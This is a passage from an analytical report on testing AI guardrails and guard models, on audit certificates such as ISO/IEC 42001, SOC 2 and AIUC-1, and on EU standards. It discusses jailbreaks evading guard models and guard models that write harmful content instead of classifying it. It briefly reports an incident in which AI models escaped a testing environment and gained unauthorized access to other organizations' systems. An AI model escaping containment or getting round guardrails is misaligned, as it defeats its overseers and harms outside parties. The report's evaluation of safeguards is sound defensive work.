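Guardrails that sort text into hazard categories are easier to test because a tester can collect examples of a category and count how many the guardrail catches. Many of these guardrails are guard models, such as Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and IBM's Granite Guardian. Developers make them by further training a language model on prompts and responses that people or other models have labeled as safe or unsafe, often with the type of hazard. The guard model labels new text, and the application blocks anything labeled unsafe.

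A guard model has a built-in coverage mapping because its categories come from its training data or instructions. "Covers hate" then means that the developer trained the model to recognize what the developer's guidelines call hate. Even if the model learned that definition perfectly, it may do badly on someone else's.

MLCommons's benchmark, AILuminate, supplies a common definition. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe its first full version, which tests how chatbots respond to prompts in 12 categories of hazard:

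- physical hazards: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons;
- nonphysical hazards: nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy;
- hazards that depend on context: sexual content and specialized advice.

The benchmark has 24,000 English prompts, half for practice and half for the official test. Each half has 1,000 prompts per category. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train their systems on them, and it holds others in reserve. The prompts imitate two kinds of user, one who asks for harmful material directly and one who knows basic ways to mislead a chatbot.

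Several language models, some of them guard models, then judge whether each response breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons also hides which models it uses for this. A developer who knew could use the same models as a guardrail and get a perfect score, because the guardrail would block exactly the responses that the judges would flag. Both would miss the same harmful responses.

The score is the percentage of responses that break the rules, and the grade depends mostly on how that score compares with a reference score. For the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring openly available systems with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores. The last column of the table assumes, for illustration, a reference score of 2%.

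| Grade | Rule | Share of violating responses if the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% violating responses | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference's score | Above 0.1%, up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's score | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference's score | 3% to just under 6% |
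| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's score | 6% or more |

A chatbot graded "Good" is therefore about as safe on this test as a good small open model, and its grade can fall to "Fair" if the open models improve, even if the chatbot stays the same. When the benchmark came out, no system had reached "Excellent".

MLCommons publishes overall and per-hazard grades for the English and French systems it has tested. A hazard grade comes much closer to the fourth claim than a tick does, because it summarizes a measured failure rate on a defined set of prompts. But for specialized advice, such as medical or legal questions, the judges look for a disclaimer and ignore whether the advice is true. A chatbot could give dangerous medical advice, add that the user should consult a doctor, and pass. This grade therefore doesn't support a tick in a vendor's misinformation row.

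Ghosh and colleagues are open about other limits:

- Each test is a single prompt and response, so it misses harm that develops over a long conversation.
- The judging models make enough errors that a system's possible scores can span several grades. They err mostly toward calling harmless responses unsafe, and because they do the same to the reference system, the effect on the grades is smaller.
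- The hazard grades go by the category of the prompt. If a prompt about defamation produces a response that helps with fraud, the failure counts under defamation.
- The test leaves out expert attackers, as well as hazards such as bias.

The grade also applies to a whole chatbot, which may refuse a harmful request before any guardrail has to act. To find out what the guardrail adds, a tester would have to run the same chatbot with and without it. Every prompt in the test is meant to draw out a harmful response, so a system that refused to answer anything would get "Excellent".

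Buyers can't yet count on finding such results. *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports that 109 models have been tested on MLCommons' family of benchmarks. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that although almost all leading developers publish results on capability benchmarks, their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks remains sparse.

### Public prompts and unseen prompts

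Keeping test prompts secret seems to matter a great deal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten freely available guard models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. A model was right if it blocked a harmful prompt or allowed a harmless one.

The most accurate model overall, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Allen AI's WildGuard-7B fell from 87.1% to 41.5%. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell the least, by 6.5 percentage points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

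Results also varied widely by type of prompt. These figures combine all ten models:

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Wrong answers | Harmful prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, by category | 100 in total | 8.9% to 27.8% | 7.8% to 24.4% |
| Two public collections of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) | 700 | 54.8% and 56.9% | 45.0% and 45.9% |
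| Five categories of new prompts | 105 | 76.6% to 96.8% | 73.8% to 87.8% |
| Harmless prompts | 510 | 17.4% | Not applicable |

Even within JailbreakBench, the models did about three times as badly in the hardest category as in the easiest, so an overall catch rate can't support a claim about one category. But each of those categories has only a few prompts, so some of the difference may be chance.

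The wrong answers outnumber the harmful prompts that were let through, probably because some models gave replies that the study's software couldn't read as either safe or unsafe. Young found that two of the guard models sometimes wrote the harmful content instead of labeling the request. In a real application, whether an unreadable reply blocks the request depends on how the developer handles it.

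The comparison between public and new prompts isn't quite fair, because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with ten of the 145 new ones. Young's totals allow an estimate for the harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the public ones and between 29% and 36% of the new ones, so it did get much worse. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about 50% of the public ones and between 46% and 53% of the new ones, so it may not have got worse. Its overall score probably dropped because the new set had a smaller share of harmless prompts, which it handled better than harmful ones.

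A buyer needs to know both a guard model's catch rate on new harmful prompts and its false alarm rate. Young suggests judging guard models mainly by how little their catch rate drops from old prompts to new ones, but a model that caught half of the harmful prompts in both groups would have no drop and still be a poor guardrail. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught a larger share of the new harmful prompts than Qwen3Guard, but it wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

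Training on the public prompts is one plausible reason for the drop, but Young can't prove it. The new prompts also differed from the public ones because their creator wrote them in styles expected to succeed, and some may not be harmful. One printed example asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access), which many people would consider an ordinary question. Even if two annotators agreed on its label, as the study's annotators nearly always did, a guard model with a narrower policy could be right to allow it.

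The results are from 2025 and cover models that anyone can download, so newer guard models and the large developers' own classifiers may do better. Three of the ten models were right more than 80% of the time on the whole set, but none was right on more than 51% of the new prompts. Whatever the exact numbers, a vendor's result on a public benchmark may be a poor guide to how its guardrail will handle new requests.

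### How many tests are enough

Suppose that a vendor has tested a guardrail on 60 new, independent examples of a category and that it caught all of them. This sounds close to perfect. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A guardrail that misses 5% of harmful requests would pass all 60 tests with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Statisticians usually rule out only miss rates that would produce such a good result less than 5% of the time, which here puts the upper limit at 4.9%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n* after *n* tests without a miss. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, a vendor therefore needs about 300 tests without a miss, and to show that it is below 0.1%, about 3,000.

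Coverage mappings make the problem worse by dividing the tests among categories. If the 60 tests are spread evenly over OWASP's ten agentic risks, each risk gets six. Catching all six is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%. The same limit applies to 60 tests that are close variants of six prompts, if the guardrail treats all the variants of a prompt alike.

Even AILuminate isn't large enough to confirm its top grade in a single category. A chatbot with no violations in 1,000 responses could still have a true violation rate of 0.3%, three times the limit for "Excellent". Some of the benchmark's prompts may also be variants of others, which would increase the uncertainty.

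The rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the requests the guardrail will face. Running more tests does not correct for an unrepresentative sample, as the fall in Qwen3Guard's results shows.

### What a 95% catch rate means in use

A catch rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how common harmful requests are. In an invented example, an application receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its guardrail catches 95% of the harmful ones (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

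| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Fifty harmful requests get through, and the residual risk depends on what they are. Fifty insults would be a nuisance, but one working recipe for a weapon could outweigh the 950 harmful requests that were caught. Of the 10,940 flags, only those 950 are correct, or about 9%. If the guardrail blocks everything it flags, nearly 10,000 harmless requests go unanswered. If staff review the flags instead, they may stop paying attention after so many false alarms.

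Better recall would hardly help with the false alarms. A guardrail that caught every harmful request would still be right in only 9.1% of its flags. For half of the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%. Current guard models can do much worse than 1%. In Young's test, Qwen3Guard caught 82% of the harmful prompts and made errors on 8.8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, it would let 180 harmful requests through in this example, and if all of its errors on harmless prompts were false alarms, fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

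A developer can usually adjust a guard model to flag less, but it will then miss more violations. A vendor that quotes only a catch rate may have chosen a setting that flags a lot, so buyers should ask for the catch rate and the false-positive rate at the same setting.

Companies can't easily measure the catch rate from their own traffic. Among the 989,060 requests that passed, 50 are harmful, or about one in 20,000. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would more likely than not find none. Flagged requests are much easier to review, but reviewing them reveals only false alarms. To measure its miss rate in live use, a company has to send known harmful test requests through the system and count how many pass.

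### Whether any set of guardrails can be complete

All of these tests assume that the people sending requests don't adapt to the guardrail. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that people who do adapt get past it far more often than ordinary tests suggest. MLCommons has a separate benchmark for such attempts, still in draft. According to NIST, it is mathematically impossible to block every attempt by adding more guardrails.

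In June 2026, NIST announced a proof by one of its senior scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every prompt an attacker might devise. The proof builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of rules can prove every true mathematical statement. NIST concludes that there will always be some prompt that makes an AI system disregard its rules.

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) starts with a policy that labels some prompts as unacceptable. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. The guardrail is a "checker" that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. Here the statement is "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than *n* bits", and the proof runs as follows.

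1. Only finitely many programs are *n* bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement must therefore be true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
2. Suppose that the checker could verify the statement for one of them. A search program could then go through all prompts and all proofs and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
3. The search program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to contain the number *n*, and writing down a million, for example, takes about 20 bits. For a large enough *n*, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
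4. A short program would then output a prompt that, according to the proof, no short program can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can never verify the statement, even though it is true of infinitely many prompts.

These steps follow a known argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, but they don't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that output a prompt, and a guardrail can block a prompt without using that length. For example, a filter can reject a request for a bomb recipe without computing the shortest program that would print the request. By Vassilev's own definition, the policy even blocks the prompts in the proof.

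The broad claim also has simple counterexamples. A guardrail that blocks every prompt is finite, and no harmful prompt gets past it. The same is true of a system that answers only 20 fixed questions, all of them harmless. Neither would be much use as a general chatbot, so a convincing theorem has to account for the harmless requests that a guardrail blocks.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers guardrails that check the programs an AI agent wants to run. It calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. No algorithm can be both under any of the non-trivial definitions of danger the paper considers, because no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is dangerous. A finite list of forbidden programs can't even be sound, since there are infinitely many dangerous programs.

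This result, unlike Vassilev's wording, allows for a vendor's guardrail that stops every dangerous program, provided it may also stop some harmless ones. Microsoft's strict mode takes this approach by forbidding every action that the rules don't explicitly permit. How well it protects the customer then depends on how well the customer has chosen the permitted actions.

Neither paper gives a miss rate. The theorems apply equally to a guardrail that misses one harmful request in a billion and one that misses every second request, because both are imperfect. They are an argument against promises of complete protection without false alarms, but they can't help a buyer choose between two products or show that a particular coverage claim is false.

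Vassilev's practical advice is sounder than the proof and doesn't depend on it. Nobody can test every possible prompt, because current models accept inputs as long as a shelf of books. NIST therefore recommends that organizations keep searching for prompts that defeat their guardrails, update the guardrails when they find one, and prepare to limit the damage when an attacker finds one first. The aim is to make finding new exploits take more resources than attackers have.

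Testers could measure progress toward that aim, for example by recording how many hours skilled people need to get past each version of a guardrail. If the time rose from two hours to two hundred between versions, the customer would have some evidence for the fifth claim, at least for the newer version and for attackers about as skilled as the testers.

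## How audits and certificates pass a mapping on

Buyers often see a badge on the vendor's website naming a standard, but not the guardrail's test results or the vendor's coverage mapping. The badge means that an outside auditor has examined some part of the company.

A hypothetical company sells a customer service AI agent that answers questions and issues refunds. Its compliance team keeps a table linking the company's own controls to the 38 controls in the annex of ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, and the company hires a certifier to audit it. Some of the information is lost at each step towards certification.

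| Step | What passes on | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The refund agent | A newer sales agent that the company left out of the audit |
| Statement of applicability | A yes or no for each control in the annex, with a reason | How much harm each control prevents |
| Evidence collection | Policies, screenshots and logs | Anything nobody recorded |
| Sampling | 25 refund approvals out of 2,000 | The other 1,975 |
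| Auditor's opinion | Whether the company meets the standard | Minor failings that the company has promised to fix |
| Certificate | The standard, the scope and the dates | The statement of applicability and the auditor's findings |
| Badge | The name of the standard | The scope and the dates |

The statement of applicability is itself a coverage mapping. The company goes through the annex, marks the controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest.

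Even a careful auditor can miss failures when checking only a sample. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every large refund, but 100 of its 2,000 large refunds (5%) went out without approval. A random sample of 25 has about a 28% chance (0.95²⁵) of including none of those 100, in which case the auditor would see a perfect record.

The buyer may lose still more detail by recording the badge as a "yes" in a supplier questionnaire. The buyer can then use that answer in its own audit as evidence that it checks its suppliers.

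Some of this loss is intended, because no buyer has time to read every supplier's logs and an audit spares them from doing so. An audited claim is also better evidence than a table the vendor filled in alone, if badly run companies are less likely to pass the audit. That depends on what the auditor examines and how strictly.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests that an organization's AI management system meets the standard's requirements within a stated scope. This system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews the organization uses to govern its AI. Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* describes a two-stage audit in which the certifier first reviews the documents and the system's design, then evaluates how well the system operates. The certificate lasts three years,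 with a surveillance audit every year. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, sets requirements for certifiers, including their competence and impartiality.

The certificate doesn't show how a model behaves, because ISO/IEC 42001 sets no maximum rate of harmful or false outputs. The refund company could still pass if it decided to accept wrong answers to 8% of questions, documented its reasons and monitored the rate. A competitor with a more accurate agent could fail because it had never assessed the risk.

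Several well-known AI companies hold this certificate. Amazon Web Services announced its certificate in November 2024, for four named services, including Bedrock, its platform for building AI applications. Anthropic followed in January 2025. The accounting firm KPMG received one in November 2025, according to CFO Dive, and Fieldguide, which sells AI agents to auditors, also has one.

CFO Dive also reports that in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed incidents in which its models had escaped from a testing environment and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It would have been wrong to read the certificate as a promise about the models' conduct. But the incidents don't show that Anthropic's certificate was undeserved. Even a good management system can't prevent every failure, though it should help a company discover and respond to them.

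### How a SOC 2 report differs

American buyers more often ask for a SOC 2 report. To produce one, an accounting firm examines a service provider's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and writes an opinion. The criteria cover security, and the provider can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months.

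A Type 2 report preserves much more of the mapping than an ISO certificate. It lists the company's controls, the auditor's test of each one and any exceptions. If two of the 25 sampled refunds had no approval, the buyer could read that and ask why. But providers usually share the full report only under a confidentiality agreement. A buyer who just asks whether the provider "has SOC 2" gains nothing from the extra detail.

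Lenny Zeltser notes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that SOC 2 covers general controls at a service organization, not risks specific to AI agents. A SOC 2 report on the refund company would normally show whether the company restricts who can change the agent's code, but not how often a customer can talk the agent into a refund it shouldn't give.

### The Delve allegations

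All of this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026, an anonymous writer accused Delve, a startup that sells audit-preparation software, of arranging for auditors not to do it. Writing in *Delve* as deepdelver (2026), the accuser claims to work for one of the startup's clients and to have shared information with other clients. Delve had raised $32 million the previous July and promised to make companies compliant in days.

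The accusations draw on files that Delve allegedly exposed through a publicly accessible spreadsheet. The files reportedly included 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 files on ISO/IEC 27001. Development Corporate, a consultancy, reports that 99.8% of the SOC 2 reports contained the same boilerplate, including its grammatical errors. The most serious charge is that Delve wrote the auditors' test procedures and conclusions before any independent review, and that audit firms then signed them.

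deepdelver also describes what the software gave a new client:

- ready-made minutes of board meetings that had never taken place;
- a risk assessment with ten default risks;
- a public "trust page" that listed security measures before the client had done any work.

The trust page listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, but the client had only run an automated scan. By deepdelver's own account, the client's staff had no time to rewrite policies they knew were inaccurate, so they adopted them anyway. If this is true, the people misled were mainly the client's customers.

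Delve denies the accusations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the company says it doesn't issue compliance reports, independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and the evidence it is accused of fabricating consisted of standard templates. Development Corporate reports that Accorp, one of two audit firms that deepdelver says handled nearly all of Delve's recent clients, has denied any affiliation with the company.

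The repeated text is weaker evidence than it looks, because accounting firms use standard wording in SOC 2 reports and clients who fill in the same template will produce similar documents. We would therefore expect a good deal of copying even if Delve's explanation were true. But that explanation doesn't account for conclusions written before the client had submitted the evidence, or for identical test results at companies with different systems. The auditors' working papers and the files' editing history could settle both points.

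deepdelver says Delve told clients that it had never failed an audit. Perhaps every client fixed its problems first. But even if nobody committed fraud, when secure and insecure clients are equally certain to pass, the report has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence that a client is secure.

### What the accountants' institute did

The AICPA has since changed how it checks SOC 2 auditors. American accounting firms undergo peer review, in which another firm inspects a selection of their work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA told reviewers in a May 2026 alert that inspecting a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. A report copied from another client's can look normal by itself.

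If a reviewer finds warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, the review team may select about five engagements from different partners and compare them. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures are identical because the firm didn't tailor its work to each client, the engagements count as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality controls or pay for outside reviews. From June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews early in the process.

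Journal of Accountancy doesn't name Delve, and describes the problem as some firms "leaning too heavily on third-party SOC platforms". According to Lema, a security vendor, the AICPA said in a separate notice about allegations against a compliance vendor that it would act against members if the auditors involved had broken professional standards or lacked a license. The AICPA can discipline only its members, not a software company. Lema also sees a gap in the system, because a new accounting firm can sell reports for some time before its first peer review.

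In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria, and CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives January 15, 2027 as the deadline for comments. New criteria can change what auditors look for, but companies will still choose and pay their own auditors.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

That arrangement gives auditors a reason to be lenient. Zeltser notes that audit firms compete for repeat business, and a client who wants a certificate quickly has little reason to return to a strict firm. Auditors also have reasons to be honest, such as protecting their reputation and license. The Delve case can't show which incentives usually have more influence, because even if every accusation is true, the files come from clients of one platform that advertised its speed, and honest audits operate under the same payment arrangement. The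 AICPA could provide a better estimate by publishing how many firms fail the new comparisons.

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The researchers randomly selected half of the factories, assigned their auditors by lottery, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

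The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of who pays the auditors. The rechecks may have mattered as much. A software audit is also harder to recheck than a smokestack reading, because much of it is judgment about documents. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that professional ethics alone will keep auditors accurate.

### Certified apps with ordinary flaws

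A certificate can be uninformative even when the auditor is honest. In *“Belt and suspenders” or “just red tape”?*, Mandal, Ami and colleagues examined 11 Android apps that control smart-home devices such as cameras. All 11 had a certificate from ioXt, an industry alliance that runs its own security standard. The researchers took the apps apart, searched for ten common encryption mistakes, and found 35 vulnerabilities in nine of the apps.

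They then repeated the search on 11 similar uncertified apps and found 22 vulnerabilities in eight of them. The samples are too small to conclude from the difference between 35 and 22 that certified apps are worse, and Mandal and colleagues conclude that the two groups are about equally vulnerable for most of the mistakes. They could clearly link only six of the 35 flaws to sensitive functions or data, so the others may matter less. But choosing among these apps by certificate would not have given a buyer any protection from the ten mistakes.

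One app from the smart-home company Tuya contained code that seemed designed to fool a reviewer. It used a weak form of encryption but assembled that method's name letter by letter from the name of a stronger one, so a quick search of the code would have found only the stronger name. Three automated scanners also missed the weak encryption. Together, the scanners raised 772 alarms about the certified apps but caught only 22 of the 35 flaws.

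Most of the flaws didn't clearly break the standard. Some requirements apply only "where possible", and others leave the tester to decide what a term means. Certifiers could therefore approve a vulnerable app without violating their own rules. They are also licensed for following proper procedures, however well or badly they find flaws, so a certifier that misses many faces little risk.

Certificates also apply to a particular version. Mandal and colleagues checked newer releases of the nine vulnerable apps and found that six were at least as vulnerable as before. The problem will probably be worse for AI agents, because a vendor can replace the underlying model without changing anything the customer sees.

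In a survey of 173 people with smart-home devices, however, an overwhelming majority trusted certified apps to be secure, though most knew little about the standards. Descriptions of certification failures didn't shake that trust.

### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City tried to make audits more useful by requiring employers to publish them. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to help select candidates. These employers must have an independent auditor check the tools for race and sex bias every year, post the results and notify applicants.

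In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers. Eighteen, under 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted a notice.

The small number of posted audits doesn't establish that almost everybody ignored the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or may be breaking the law. No public register shows which employers use these tools, so outsiders can't calculate the compliance rate. This is the scope problem from the start of the section, made harder because the public can't see what each employer decided.

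The posted audits report an impact ratio, which is the selection rate for one group divided by the rate for the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, and nearly all of the posted ratios were above it. The tools may be that fair, but an employer with a bad result could also drop the tool or decide that the law didn't apply, and its audit would never appear in the sample.

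Enforcement hasn't resolved the uncertainty. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of noncompliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### AIUC-1 and the role of insurance

A newer scheme, AIUC-1, is meant to fix several of these weaknesses for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched it in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the startup raised $15 million that year to build insurance, audits and certification for agents. Zeltser counts more than 50 controls in six domains, with a coverage mapping to MITRE ATLAS and OWASP's list for agents. An outside auditor collects evidence about the controls, and AIUC tests the agent itself, with retests every quarter.

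The tests are the main advance over a table of controls, which would cover only the agent's settings. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, addressed to an international body of financial regulators, gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorized refund. The vendor first shows its settings, transaction limits and logs of the agent's actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The final report records the results and the residual risk, and the institution that uses the agent decides whether that risk is acceptable.

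CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarizes two controls as "implement or document guardrails", one against AI-enabled cyberattacks and the other against catastrophic misuse. Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. The evidence may therefore be weakest for the most serious harms. Zeltser adds that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers.

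KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent that interviews the firm's staff about their expertise. CFO Dive reports that more than 900 tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities. Even if the agent had passed 900 tests without a minor failure, its true failure rate could still be 0.33% by the rule of three. KPMG's Aisha Tahirkheli fairly described the certificate as "evidence of rigor" that doesn't provide immunity from risks.

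A vendor with an AIUC-1 certificate often has others. Fieldguide, for example, holds AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. Sensiba, an audit firm, says companies can reuse overlapping ISO/IEC 42001 controls for AIUC-1, so the certificates are only partly independent evidence.

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it also helps applicants close gaps before testing. ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers, by contrast, answer to separate accreditation bodies. Zeltser compares AIUC's arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated those securities.

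AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on a careless certificate, because losses on certified agents would hit their insurance business. Rating agencies had no comparable exposure to the securities they rated, so the reply has some force. How much depends on the insurer's profit from each vendor:

profit = fees + premium − expected insured losses

In an invented example, each vendor pays its insurer $100,000 a year in fees and premiums. A careful vendor's agent causes $30,000 in expected insured losses, and a careless vendor's causes $80,000. The insurer makes $70,000 on the first and $20,000 on the second, so it gains by certifying both. If the careless vendor's agent also causes $300,000 of harm that the policy doesn't cover, the insurer's profit stays the same. The insurer has a reason to refuse a vendor only if its expected insured losses exceed $100,000, and even then it could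 raise the premium instead.

Insurance therefore rewards an accurate estimate of insured losses rather than a strict standard. The incentive weakens further if another company bears most of the losses, or if a young insurer accepts them for a while to win customers. Two certified vendors can pose very different risks and pay very different premiums for the same cover, so a buyer might learn more from the premium than from the certificate, but vendors advertise the certificate. When the voice-AI company ElevenLabs obtained insurance through AIUC-1, its co-founder Mati Staniszewski said the certification would help companies "deploy at scale with confidence", according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

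The AICPA is now lending its authority to the scheme. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA and AIUC are developing a joint certification for AI systems and agents. The Journal of Accountancy reports that a full launch is expected in early 2027, after a pilot. Accountants' professional rules could make the evidence collection more reliable, but they wouldn't remove AIUC's financial interest if it kept selling the insurance.

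To learn from claims data whether the incentive works, an insurer would have to compare losses on certified and uncertified agents that do similar work with similar authority, or losses before and after certification. No such figures appear to be public, and the scheme is so young that even complete records might contain few large losses. AIUC has proposed that financial institutions classify incidents and near misses in a common way, recording the source of each failure, the harm it caused and the control that prevented or limited the loss. With those records and counts of how often each control failed, insurers could estimate how effective each control is.

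## When the law gives weight to a mapping

Courts and regulators sometimes can't ignore a coverage mapping the way a buyer can, because several laws give companies an advantage for following a published standard. In the European Union, a product that follows an approved standard for a legal requirement gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets that requirement. In some US states, a safe harbor protects a company from liability if it followed a recognized framework.

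### The presumption of conformity, step by step

The EU's AI Act classes software for ranking job applicants as high-risk, meaning that it could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 17 requires a company that sells such software to have a quality management system, with written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. The article is fairly general, so the company may not know whether its procedures are good enough.

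A harmonized standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is meant to remove that doubt. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the process:

1. The Commission asks two standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, for a standard and specifies which legal requirements it should cover.
2. A joint committee of experts from industry, academia and civil society drafts it. Commission staff attend the meetings but don't write the text.
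3. An annex maps the requirements in the AI Act to the clauses of the standard.
4. The Commission reviews whether the standard accurately reflects the law.
5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The presumption starts on that day.
6. The company follows the standard. An authority that considers the company's quality management inadequate now has to prove it.

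The annex in the third step is a crosswalk, and on the page it looks much like a vendor's table.

| | Vendor's coverage mapping | Annex to a harmonized standard |
|---|---|---|
| What it links | Risks and product features | Legal requirements and clauses of a standard |
| Who writes it | The vendor | The standards bodies |
| Who checks it | Often nobody | The Commission |
| Its effect | Buyers make of it what they like | Authorities must presume that a company following the clauses complies |

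If a clause only intersects with a legal requirement, in NIST's sense, a company could satisfy the clause and still break the law. The Commission therefore has to establish that the clauses together cover everything in the requirement. Under the AI Act, the presumption of conformity applies only to the extent that the standard covers the requirement.

Even a perfect annex gives no information about a particular product. Someone still has to judge whether the company follows the standard, and the AI Act lets the company do this itself for most stand-alone high-risk systems. Unlike a mistake in that judgment, which affects one company's products, a mistake in the annex would benefit every company that uses the standard.

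That makes the European Commission's review important, and it may be less independent than the table suggests. In a recent decision on digital product passports, the Commission wrote that it had assessed the standards "together with CEN, Cenelec and ETSI", the bodies that develop harmonized standards. These bodies have useful expertise, but they also have an interest in seeing their work approved.

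Outsiders also find the drafting hard to follow. Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's handling of AI standards. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on November 27 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open.

### One AI standard so far

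EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, is the finished version of the draft that documents from early 2026 call prEN 18286. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on July 12, 2026, and it became applicable on October 14, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) already called it the first harmonized standard for the AI Act, but a company that followed it in August didn't yet have the presumption of conformity.

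The Commission has requested standards in ten areas. Quality management was the only one with a published harmonized standard when the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) was last updated, on October 21, 2026. Standards for accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and human oversight are among those still in development. The recruitment company can therefore get a presumption about how it organizes its work, but it has to show by other means that its software is accurate. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It points their developers to a code of practice, which carries no presumption.

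The standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The EU responded by postponing the duties that the standards were meant to support. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the late standards as one of its reasons. It dates from July 8, 2026, and appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, nine days before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by a law firm, gives the new dates:

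| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment, education and biometrics | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI embedded in products that EU safety law already regulates | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

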